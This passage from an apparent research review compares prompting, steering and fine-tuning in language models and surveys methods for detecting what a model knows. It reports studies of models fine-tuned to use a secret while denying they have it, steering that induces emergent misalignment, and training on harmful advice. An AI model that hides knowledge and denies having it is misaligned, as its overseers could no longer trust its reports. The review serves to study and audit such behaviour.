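| 0 | 16 | 27% |
| 1 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 73% |

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants for each persona and predicted the model's answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average, and predicted and actual crossover points at 0.97. The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 0.96 on a task without personas, where the examples used sentiment labels with swapped meanings. It was 0.87 for traits the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

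The formula works only for moderate steering. With stronger steering, the answers drifted towards 50% even after many examples. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The good fit shows that the effects of the examples and the steering vector on the log-odds add together, but this could happen even if the two involved different concepts. For these five personas, the in-character answer is usually the opposite of what the assistant would normally say. The model might therefore learn "answer unlike your usual self" from the examples, while the vector represents psychopathy. The formula also can't establish that steering changes the starting odds, because a fixed amount of extra evidence would have the same effect.

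Bigelow and colleagues ran one exploratory test inside the model, and the result is hard to explain with their account. They recomputed the steering vector from prompts that already contained examples. Its cosine similarity with the original vector dropped suddenly after a single example. With all vectors set to the same length, the new ones also steered less strongly. If examples simply moved the model along a fixed direction, that direction should have stayed about the same.

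In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison of behaviour to fine-tuning. One of their methods was LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. They multiplied the trained additions by different factors, as one varies the strength of a steering vector. The log-odds of answers that fit the target concept followed similar curves for fine-tuning and steering, rising linearly at first and then levelling off.

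A weight change and a steering vector still act differently on individual texts. If a layer computes *Wh + b*, changing its weights by *ΔW* adds *ΔWh* to the output. This term depends on the activation *h*, while a steering vector adds the same amount to every activation.

### A fine-tuned model that acts as if prompted

More direct evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated data. One copy of a model, the teacher, gets the system prompt "You love cats." and writes sequences of numbers. Researchers filter out any reference to cats and fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

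Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared two shifts in the activations:

- The prompt's shift is the original model's average activation with the cat prompt, minus its average with a neutral prompt.
- The fine-tuning shift is the student's average activation minus the original model's, both with a neutral prompt.

The cosine between the two rose steadily during training for every trait tested. It stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt.

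Adding the fine-tuning shift to the original model made it express the trait more often. Resetting the student's activations along the direction of that shift to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait's expression. Removing the prompt's shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers left the student with almost none of the trait. Steering the teacher with the prompt's shift, without the cat prompt, still passed the trait on to the student.

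Some preferences don't transfer this way, and steering helps predict which ones. Across 16 animals, the better the prompt's shift worked as a steering vector in Qwen2.5-7B, the more the student came to prefer that animal (a rank correlation of 0.75). Steering had no effect for four of the animals, and preferences for those four didn't transfer.

In this setting, prompting, fine-tuning and steering work largely through the same direction. But the student learns by imitating text from a prompted teacher model, so training may copy whatever shift the teacher had. Blank and colleagues found that students learn even random steering vectors from a teacher's text, although these vectors produce no recognisable trait. A model fine-tuned on a supervisor's verdicts has no such shift to copy.

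The result also depends on the fine-tuning method. The students acquired traits only with LoRA, and fine-tuning all the weights did not raise the preference in any of three models. Even with LoRA, the shift did not reproduce the full effect in Qwen.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the same subtraction to models fine-tuned on narrow tasks and uses the result as a steering vector that makes the original model misaligned on other subjects. This suggests that the shift from fine-tuning can work as a steering vector even when the training data doesn't come from a prompted copy of the model.

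### Why a similarity above 0.90 may mean little

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned personalities in Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned ten copies of the model on dialogues, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five personality trait, such as extraversion. They then gave a personality questionnaire to these copies and to the original model with a personality prompt. The cosine similarity between prompted and fine-tuned activations was above 0.90 at every layer. They conclude that the original model already represents these traits and that fine-tuning brings them out.

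This cosine compares whole activations, whereas Blank and colleagues compared shifts. Whole activations can be similar for reasons unrelated to personality, since the questions are the same, the weights are nearly the same, and activations tend to share a large common component. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) mentions early studies that found token activations concentrated in narrow cones.

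Suppose the common component has length 10, and prompting and fine-tuning each add a shift of length 2 perpendicular to it. If the two shifts are also perpendicular to each other, the activations have a cosine of 100/104 ≈ 0.96. If the shifts point in opposite directions, the cosine is 96/104 ≈ 0.92. Two methods could therefore exceed the 0.90 mark even if they pushed the personality in opposite directions.

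The problem is probably worst in early layers. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured how much the activations for the same text differ between two instructions, and found a difference of 0.01 or less in early layers and between 0.1 and 1 near the output.

A better comparison would subtract the original model's activation for the same question under a neutral prompt, then check whether the resulting shifts are more similar for matching traits than for mismatched ones, such as a prompt for extraversion and fine-tuning for neuroticism. Sun and colleagues provide part of a baseline. Without a personality prompt, the similarity between the original and fine-tuned models fell in deeper layers, so the prompt does seem to bring them closer. But a prompt for any personality might do that if it makes the model talk like a person instead of an AI assistant.

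Sun and colleagues found that the weight changes for the ten personalities had cosines above 0.3 with each other, even though the ten include opposite ends of the same trait. Subtracting the change for the low end of a trait should have raised the model's score for that trait, but for all five traits it lowered the score. They suggest that the changes share a conversational style, and that subtracting one also damages the model's ability to hold a conversation.

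Another approach is to compare many prompts in a single model. If some prompts come closer to a reference state than others, a component that all the activations share can't explain the difference. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen models fine-tuned on harmful advice. Every training example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

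They then measured how close other prompts brought the model's activations to their average on the training examples. This closeness predicted more accurately than similarity of wording which prompts would bring back the misaligned behaviour.

| Behaviour and model size | Rank correlation with closeness of activations | Rank correlation with similarity of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
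| Misaligned answers, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Differently worded prompts can therefore lead a fine-tuned model to similar states and similar behaviour. Kwon and colleagues caution that these are correlations, because they did not move the activations closer to the training state to see whether the behaviour changed too.

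### States that no prompt produces

The case against a shared state begins with a theorem. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely produces an activation that no prompt could produce. The proof has three main ideas:

1. A model has a finite vocabulary, so one could list all its possible prompts. The activations that prompts can produce also form a list, whereas the space of activations is continuous.
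2. Take a steered activation and the activation from one prompt on the list. The squared distance between them is a very smooth function of the model's weights. A function of this kind is either zero for all weights or zero only for a set of weights that has probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case.
3. An exact match with any one prompt therefore has probability zero. Adding up these probabilities over the whole list still gives zero.

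The probability is over the random weights a model has before training, and the result still holds after any finite number of training steps. It applies to mean differences computed from at least two texts per class. Someone could choose a vector that makes one token's activation match an activation from another prompt, but the activations would almost surely differ again at the next token.

The theorem doesn't bound the distance between a steered activation and the nearest one that a prompt can produce. If we start at a mark on a ruler with marks every 0.001 centimetres and move a random distance along it, we will almost surely not land exactly on another mark, but we will always be within 0.0005 centimetres of one. Likewise, adding a millionth of a steering vector to an activation would give one that no prompt could produce, but the model's answers would hardly change.

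Exact equality is also too strict a test for a shared concept. The proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. By this standard, "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Paris located in France?" lead to different states, even though they mean the same thing.

Mishra and colleagues measured some distances between steered and prompted activations in three models with at most about a billion parameters, though they leave a theory of closeness to future work. They steered each model and searched, token by token, for the prompt with the nearest activations. Even the best match was clearly some distance away, and it was usually the original prompt, which the model answered in its normal way. The search covered only prompts of the same length as the original, so a longer prompt might have come closer.

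Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of an assistant complying with requests it would normally refuse. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B refused less often, as it does under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. They conclude that examples and steering are not equivalent inside the model, even if Bigelow and colleagues' account is a useful abstraction.

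The growing distance is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding dozens of examples to a prompt also changes many features unrelated to refusal. Suppose an activation has two components, one that controls refusal and one that represents other features of the prompt. It starts at (0, 0), steering moves it to (2, 0), and the examples move it to (2, 5). The distance to the steered activation grows from 2 to 5 when the examples are added, even though they change refusal by exactly as much as steering does. Measuring the change along the refusal direction alone would help show whether the examples and steering have the same effect on refusal.

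### Prompts act more strongly on some tokens

A prompt also changes a model's activations by different amounts at different tokens, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took responses that a model had written under an instruction such as "be sycophantic" and ran them through the model with and without that instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token, which measures the prompt's effect there, was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

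They designed a steering method that varies in the same way. It multiplies a fixed direction *v* by a strength that depends on the current activation:

*max(0, w · h + b)*

The researchers trained *v*, *w* and *b* to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. They set the overall strength so that the coherence of the text was always 80 out of 100. The table shows average scores out of 100 for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) when steering in one layer.

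| Model | Mean difference, constant strength | Trained vector, constant strength | Trained vector, strength varies by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.1 | 79.3 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 71.6 | 83.3 |

In the two Llama models, most of the gain over the mean difference came from training the vector. Varying the strength added another 10 to 12 points in each model.

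Single-layer steering still did worse than prompting when compared at the higher coherence of prompted text. Steering in every layer closed this gap, but steering at a constant strength then worked almost as well as varying the strength, and slightly better in Llama-3.2-3B. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model redistributes the effect of constant steering to the appropriate tokens in later layers.

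For several instructions about the format of a reply, training a single steering direction barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, even when the steering strength varied. These prompts probably change the activations along more than one direction.

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely steering reproduces a prompt's effect. If *Δ_prompt* is the shift caused by the prompt and *Δ_steer* the shift caused by steering, the relative error is

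*‖Δ_prompt − Δ_steer‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖*

The error is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 without steering. The measure compares shifts, so a large common component can't make the methods look similar.

For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, they compared the steered states with those from other prompts that asked for the same trait in different words. From layer 10 onwards, their varying steering, applied in all layers, had a lower error than the reworded prompts. So a steered state can be unreachable in Mishra and colleagues' sense and still be closer to a prompted state than the state a reworded prompt produces. But this method was trained to imitate prompted activations, so the result doesn't carry over to steering vectors in general.

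The single-layer methods did worse than no steering in the layer where they acted, with an error above 1. The error fell below 1 in later layers. The model seems to bring an unusual activation closer to what a prompt would produce.

### Examples and fine-tuning in different layers

In 2024, Doimo and colleagues found that examples in the prompt and fine-tuning affect different parts of a model. They gave Llama and Mistral models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and either put five worked examples before each question or fine-tuned the model to a similar accuracy. They then clustered the activations at the prompt's last token and scored how well the clusters matched the subjects and the answer letters, from 0 (no correspondence) to 1 (a perfect match).

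In Llama-3-8B, putting five examples in the prompt raised the match between clusters and subjects in early layers from below 0.27 to 0.82. Fine-tuning mainly affected later layers, where the match between clusters and answer letters was about 0.25 after fine-tuning and less than 0.05 with examples. This gap was much smaller in Llama-3-70B, where the match was about 0.45 after fine-tuning and 0.35 to 0.40 with examples.

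No one seems to have directly replicated the result with newer models. In a later study of emotion categories by Kirsanov and colleagues, examples also reorganised the activations from early layers onwards, which is consistent with part of the result.

The clusters by subject may partly reflect text shared between prompts, if the five examples came from the same subject as the question, as is usual on this test. The results also concern how a model arranges different questions, and two models could arrange them differently but still use the same direction to mark an answer as correct.

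### One concept by different routes

Most of these results fit the idea that the methods reach a common concept in different ways. Even where the resulting activations differ, later layers may process them similarly. Something similar can happen with tasks, where the function vectors derived from instructions and from examples share only some of their attention heads, and with steering vectors, which can point in different directions but have similar effects.

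Some evidence suggests that later processing converges. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that different methods for steering refusal rely on interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. The paper compared steering methods with each other, so it doesn't show that a prompt uses the same circuits.

To test for a common concept, researchers need to compare the shifts that two methods cause, include a suitable control, and check whether the shared part of the shift changes behaviour. Only the experiments on subliminal learning do all of this. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison with equivalent prompts is a good test of whether the states are close, but it doesn't isolate the shared part and intervene on it. Bigelow et al. and Xu et al. compare behaviour, which could be similar for other reasons. The personality study lacks a suitable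 control, the theorem rules out only exact equality, and Doimo et al. did not look for a common direction.

Steering and changes to the weights can both have side effects. Xu and colleagues found that increasing the strength of either method lowered the probability of a valid answer, whichever kind of answer it was. They attribute this to activations leaving the region that the model learned to handle in training. Combining methods can also have side effects. In four models, adding single-layer steering of varying strength to a prompt raised accuracy on format instructions by 7 to 24 percentage points but made the text slightly to moderately less coherent.

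Even in the subliminal learning experiments, the shared direction could mean "likes pets" rather than "likes cats", since both would lead the model to name a cat as its favourite animal. To distinguish the two, one could ask the prompted, fine-tuned and steered models to choose between a dog and an owl. For truth, the statement about the platypus could serve the same purpose.

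## When methods disagree about what the same model knows

Suppose one method indicates that a model knows whether male platypuses are venomous, and another indicates that it doesn't. The two methods might track different concepts, or one might just require more confidence than the other.

### Six ways to decide whether a model knows an answer

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six methods for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. Each method accepts or rejects the question:

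- Token probability: accept if the model gives its answer a high enough probability.
- Stated confidence: ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, and accept if the number is high enough.
- Trained classifier: predict from the model's activations whether its answer is correct.
- Self-reflection: ask the model whether its answer is true or false.
- More information: ask whether it needs more information, and reject if it says yes.
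- None of the above: add this option to the question, and reject if the model chooses it.

Two methods agree on a question if both accept it or both reject it. Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 1,000 questions from HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. The stated confidence and "none of the above" methods agreed on only 7% of these questions, as did the trained classifier and the "more information" method. On exam questions, the first pair agreed on 54%.

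The 7% agreement between the two methods follows almost entirely from how many questions each one rejected. Stated confidence rejected 99.4% and "none of the above" rejected 6.8%. With these rates, their agreement has to be between 6.2% and 7.4%, however each method ranks the questions. So although 7% is far below the 50% expected from two coin flips, it doesn't show that the methods rank questions in opposite ways.

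In the table, two methods rank 1,000 questions in the same order, from most to least confident, and differ only in how many they accept.

| Accepted by one method | Accepted by the other | Both accept | Both reject | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| 300 | 700 | 300 | 300 | 60% |
| 100 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 6 | 932 | 6 | 68 | 7.4% |

If two methods rank the questions identically but reject shares *r₁* and *r₂* of them, they agree on a share of *1 − |r₁ − r₂|*. A "none of the above" option has no adjustable threshold, but the model's tendency to choose it acts as one.

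High agreement can be just as uninformative. "More information" rejected 6.4% of the HellaSwag questions, and "none of the above" rejected 6.8%. Two unrelated methods with these rates would agree on about 88% of the questions because both accept nearly everything. Zhao and colleagues found that this pair agreed most across their experiments (62 to 89%). They suggest that the two methods use a similar signal, but the rejection rates may explain much of the agreement.

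The extreme rates come partly from how the methods set their thresholds. Stated confidence uses the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on a separate set of questions, and some of these thresholds were as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. Mistral answered about 63% of the HellaSwag questions incorrectly, so a method with a weak signal could do well by rejecting nearly every answer. Stated confidence made the right decision on 63% of the questions this way, while "none of the above" made the right decision on 40%.

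Thresholds don't explain all of the disagreement. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the answer options, self-reflection still rejected 43 to 46% of the HellaSwag questions, but more than a third of its individual decisions changed. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because shuffling can also change which answer the model is judging.

### Knowledge that shows in activations but not in answers

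Comparing rankings avoids the problem with thresholds. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's written answer was correct. The probes worked best at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with every score taken at those tokens.

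| Score | Trivia | Pronoun references | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lowest score the model gave any answer token | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, such as those the model usually got wrong. But they grouped the questions by how often the model was right. On questions it usually gets wrong, its default answer is wrong almost by definition, so even a moderately good probe will look much better there.

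Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this kind of comparison into a definition of knowledge. For each question, they form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and calculate

*K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs*

*K* depends on the score used to compute it. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher *K* than any external one.

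For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so the question is easy to get wrong. Two of the six candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were incorrect, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs when answers were scored by the model's probability of writing them, in five when scored by the model's own verdict on each, and in all eight when scored by a probe.

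The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe had the highest *K* in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its *K* was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

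The model's judgement of an answer was always the best external score, ahead of the probability of writing that answer. A model can therefore recognise some correct answers that it is unlikely to write. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

### Whether the probe learned the task itself

A probe trained on labels may learn to do the task instead of detecting knowledge already in the model. For instance, it might learn from the labels that answers containing "Buses" tend to be right when the question is about a bus, and use the model's activations only to identify which words are present.

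Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against this. They trained the probe on separate questions, chosen so that they didn't reveal the facts in the test. They used a linear probe, which limits what the probe itself can compute. Because *K* compares answers to the same question, detecting which questions were easy couldn't improve the probe's score.

They also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer. If the activations contain nothing about whether an answer is correct, training will push the probe towards any other feature that predicts the label. For each training question, they used the model's top answer as the correct example and a less typical sample as the incorrect one, so the labels fit "most probable" as well as "correct". But a probe that had learned only probability wouldn't have ranked answers so much better than the probability itself, and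 it would have given low scores to correct answers that the model never wrote.

The comparison still favours the probe because it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores used no training. Fine-tuning the model on the same labels to judge answers would be a fairer test of how much knowledge is hidden. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only three external scores, although their definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external score.

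### Models trained to keep a secret

In studies of hidden knowledge, researchers have to infer what the model knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided this by giving models a known secret. They fine-tuned three kinds of model to use a piece of information but deny having it:

- One gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it.
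- One follows an additional instruction that appears in the prompt in encoded form.
- One gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender, which it learned in training.

Separate tests confirmed that the models could use their secrets. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret using different methods. Some methods used only the secret-keeping model's input and output text. Others used its activations, for example by converting those from a middle layer into the words they made most probable.

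When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best text-based methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. Activation-based methods also helped with these two secrets, but less. Nearly every method did badly on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, so the activations may not contain the secret at that moment.

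Cywiński and colleagues also applied the activation methods to the original models, which had no secret. The auditor then gained nothing, except for a small benefit with the hidden instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control helps rule out the possibility that the methods just suggest plausible guesses. In an earlier version of the study, the activation methods looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the training data consisted almost entirely of examples about the secret, which left obvious traces in the activations. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

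### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the model under study for this purpose. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. If *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and *v* is the activation to interpret, they replace *h* with

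*h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖*

This adds a vector with the direction of *v* and the length of *h*. The oracle then generates a text answer. Its training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about another model's instructions, yes/no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and predictions of the text before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the secret-keeping models. The oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on activations, and identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They matched or beat the best text-based method on two of the three secrets. But the oracles are often wrong, and they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

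No family of methods was best on every task. Supervised probes did best at judging factual answers, where researchers had labels and the task involved no concealment. Text-based methods worked very well for two of the secrets. Oracles were the best activation-based methods and needed no labelled examples of the secrets. In an informal test, however, Karvonen and colleagues found that simple prompting was also good at detecting made-up answers.

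*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text. An oracle asked whether a statement is true could recover the statement and judge it using its own knowledge. This would amount to prompting a copy of the model, so agreement between the oracle and an ordinary prompt would be weak evidence that the two methods had independently found the same concept. The problem is smaller for secrets that don't appear in the text.

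### Noise, thresholds and unequal access

Methods may disagree about what a model knows for at least four reasons: noise or thresholds may produce the disagreement, the methods may have unequal access to the same concept, they may measure different concepts, or the model may have no determinate belief to find. More than one of these may apply to the same case.

Two methods may disagree only because their thresholds differ. A researcher can test this by adjusting the thresholds so that both methods reject the same share of questions. If they still disagree, repeating each method with equivalent prompts helps show whether noise could be the cause. Suppose both methods track the same yes-or-no fact and each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Two runs of the same method would then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions, and so would one run of each method. If the two methods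 disagree much more often than two runs of the same method do, this kind of noise isn't enough to explain the disagreement.

Unequal access means both methods track the same concept, but one does so less accurately. The probability of writing an answer, the model's verdict on it and the probe's score might all reflect what the model knows, each more accurately than the last. One test is to compare each method's AUROC on ordinary questions and on equally difficult disagreement cases, such as true statements that a supervisor would reject. A method with weak access to truth should have about the same AUROC on both, perhaps 0.70. A method that tracks the supervisor's opinion should fall below 0.5 on the disagreement cases. One that tracks a mix of truth and the supervisor's opinion should also do worse on those cases, but may stay above 0.5.

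### Different concepts

The methods that Zhao and colleagues compared don't all measure the same thing. Their trained classifier predicts whether an answer is correct, while "more information" concerns whether the model would request more information. A person may be wrong but too confident to want more information, or may guess correctly and still want a lot more. Mistral's "knowledge" could therefore mean correctness under the classifier and confidence under "more information".

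Researchers could test whether a method tracks correctness or confidence by using questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly, or hesitantly but correctly. A method that tracks correctness should accept only the hesitant, correct answers, while one that tracks confidence should accept only the confident, wrong ones.

Some of the hidden knowledge may also reflect a difference between concepts. The probability of writing "BMW" depends on how often texts link that name to "B58", as well as on what the model represents about the bus. Orgad and colleagues suggest that a preference for likely text may override information about truth. In that case, the probability of an answer would be a good measure of what the model is about to say, rather than of its best estimate. The model's verdict on an answer is a fairer comparison with the probe, because the verdict is at least about correctness.

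### No determinate belief

The first three explanations assume that there is something definite for the methods to find. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: it should mostly be right about simple matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
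- Coherence: it should give compatible results for a statement, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work for different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it to produce its output, in a way that fits the role of a belief.

Accuracy, coherence and use are each insufficient alone to show that a readout tracks what the model believes. On simple facts, an accurate readout could be tracking what most people believe. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the truth, as in contrast-consistent search, but popular opinion can be fairly coherent too. To test whether the model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on it, and it is hard to say in advance how the output should change. For example, a model that informs people and one that deceives them would both do better with true beliefs,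 but they would write different things.

Herrmann and Levinstein think it wouldn't be very helpful to say that a model has beliefs if none of its representations meets the standards reasonably well. In that case, two methods could disagree without either being wrong about what the model believes.

Evidence is mixed on whether models have definite beliefs. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which models reported probabilities that broke basic rules of probability. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a change of context easily alters a model's apparent beliefs. It treats a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. But *The MASK Benchmark* found that larger models pass consistency checks more often, so a belief that is indeterminate in a small model may be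 more definite in a larger one.

A partial representation can still be useful. The probes that Orgad and colleagues trained transferred poorly between tasks that require different skills, so they do badly on uniformity. But within a task, they detected mistakes and chose better answers, which could be valuable in medicine or law. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that a model might track truth piecemeal and have beliefs in some sense without a single representation of them. Researchers sometimes have to apply only some of the standards. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied subjective questions, where accuracy isn't testable, so it relied on coherence and consistency.

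This is a good reason to use a probe for the task it was trained on, but it doesn't support conclusions about other subjects. If a model represents the correctness of legal and medical answers separately, a prompt and a probe trained on legal answers might track the same thing in law but different things in medicine.

Researchers can test whether a model has a determinate belief about a fact by presenting the fact in many forms and checking whether each method's results are coherent. If two methods each give stable, coherent results but contradict each other, they probably track different concepts. If every method, including a well-trained probe, gives results that change with the form of the question, the model may have no determinate belief about that fact. The absence of a belief can't be shown conclusively this way, because a better method might still find one.

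Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies, including facts such as a person's favourite food. The models answered more than 80% of open questions about these facts correctly, but did hardly better than chance on yes/no versions. It is hard to tell from this whether the models had only learned to complete one kind of sentence, or had general beliefs that they couldn't use to answer yes/no questions. Training a model on yes/no questions about half of the people, then testing it on the other half, would help decide. If the model already had the beliefs, the training should also improve its yes/no answers about the other half.
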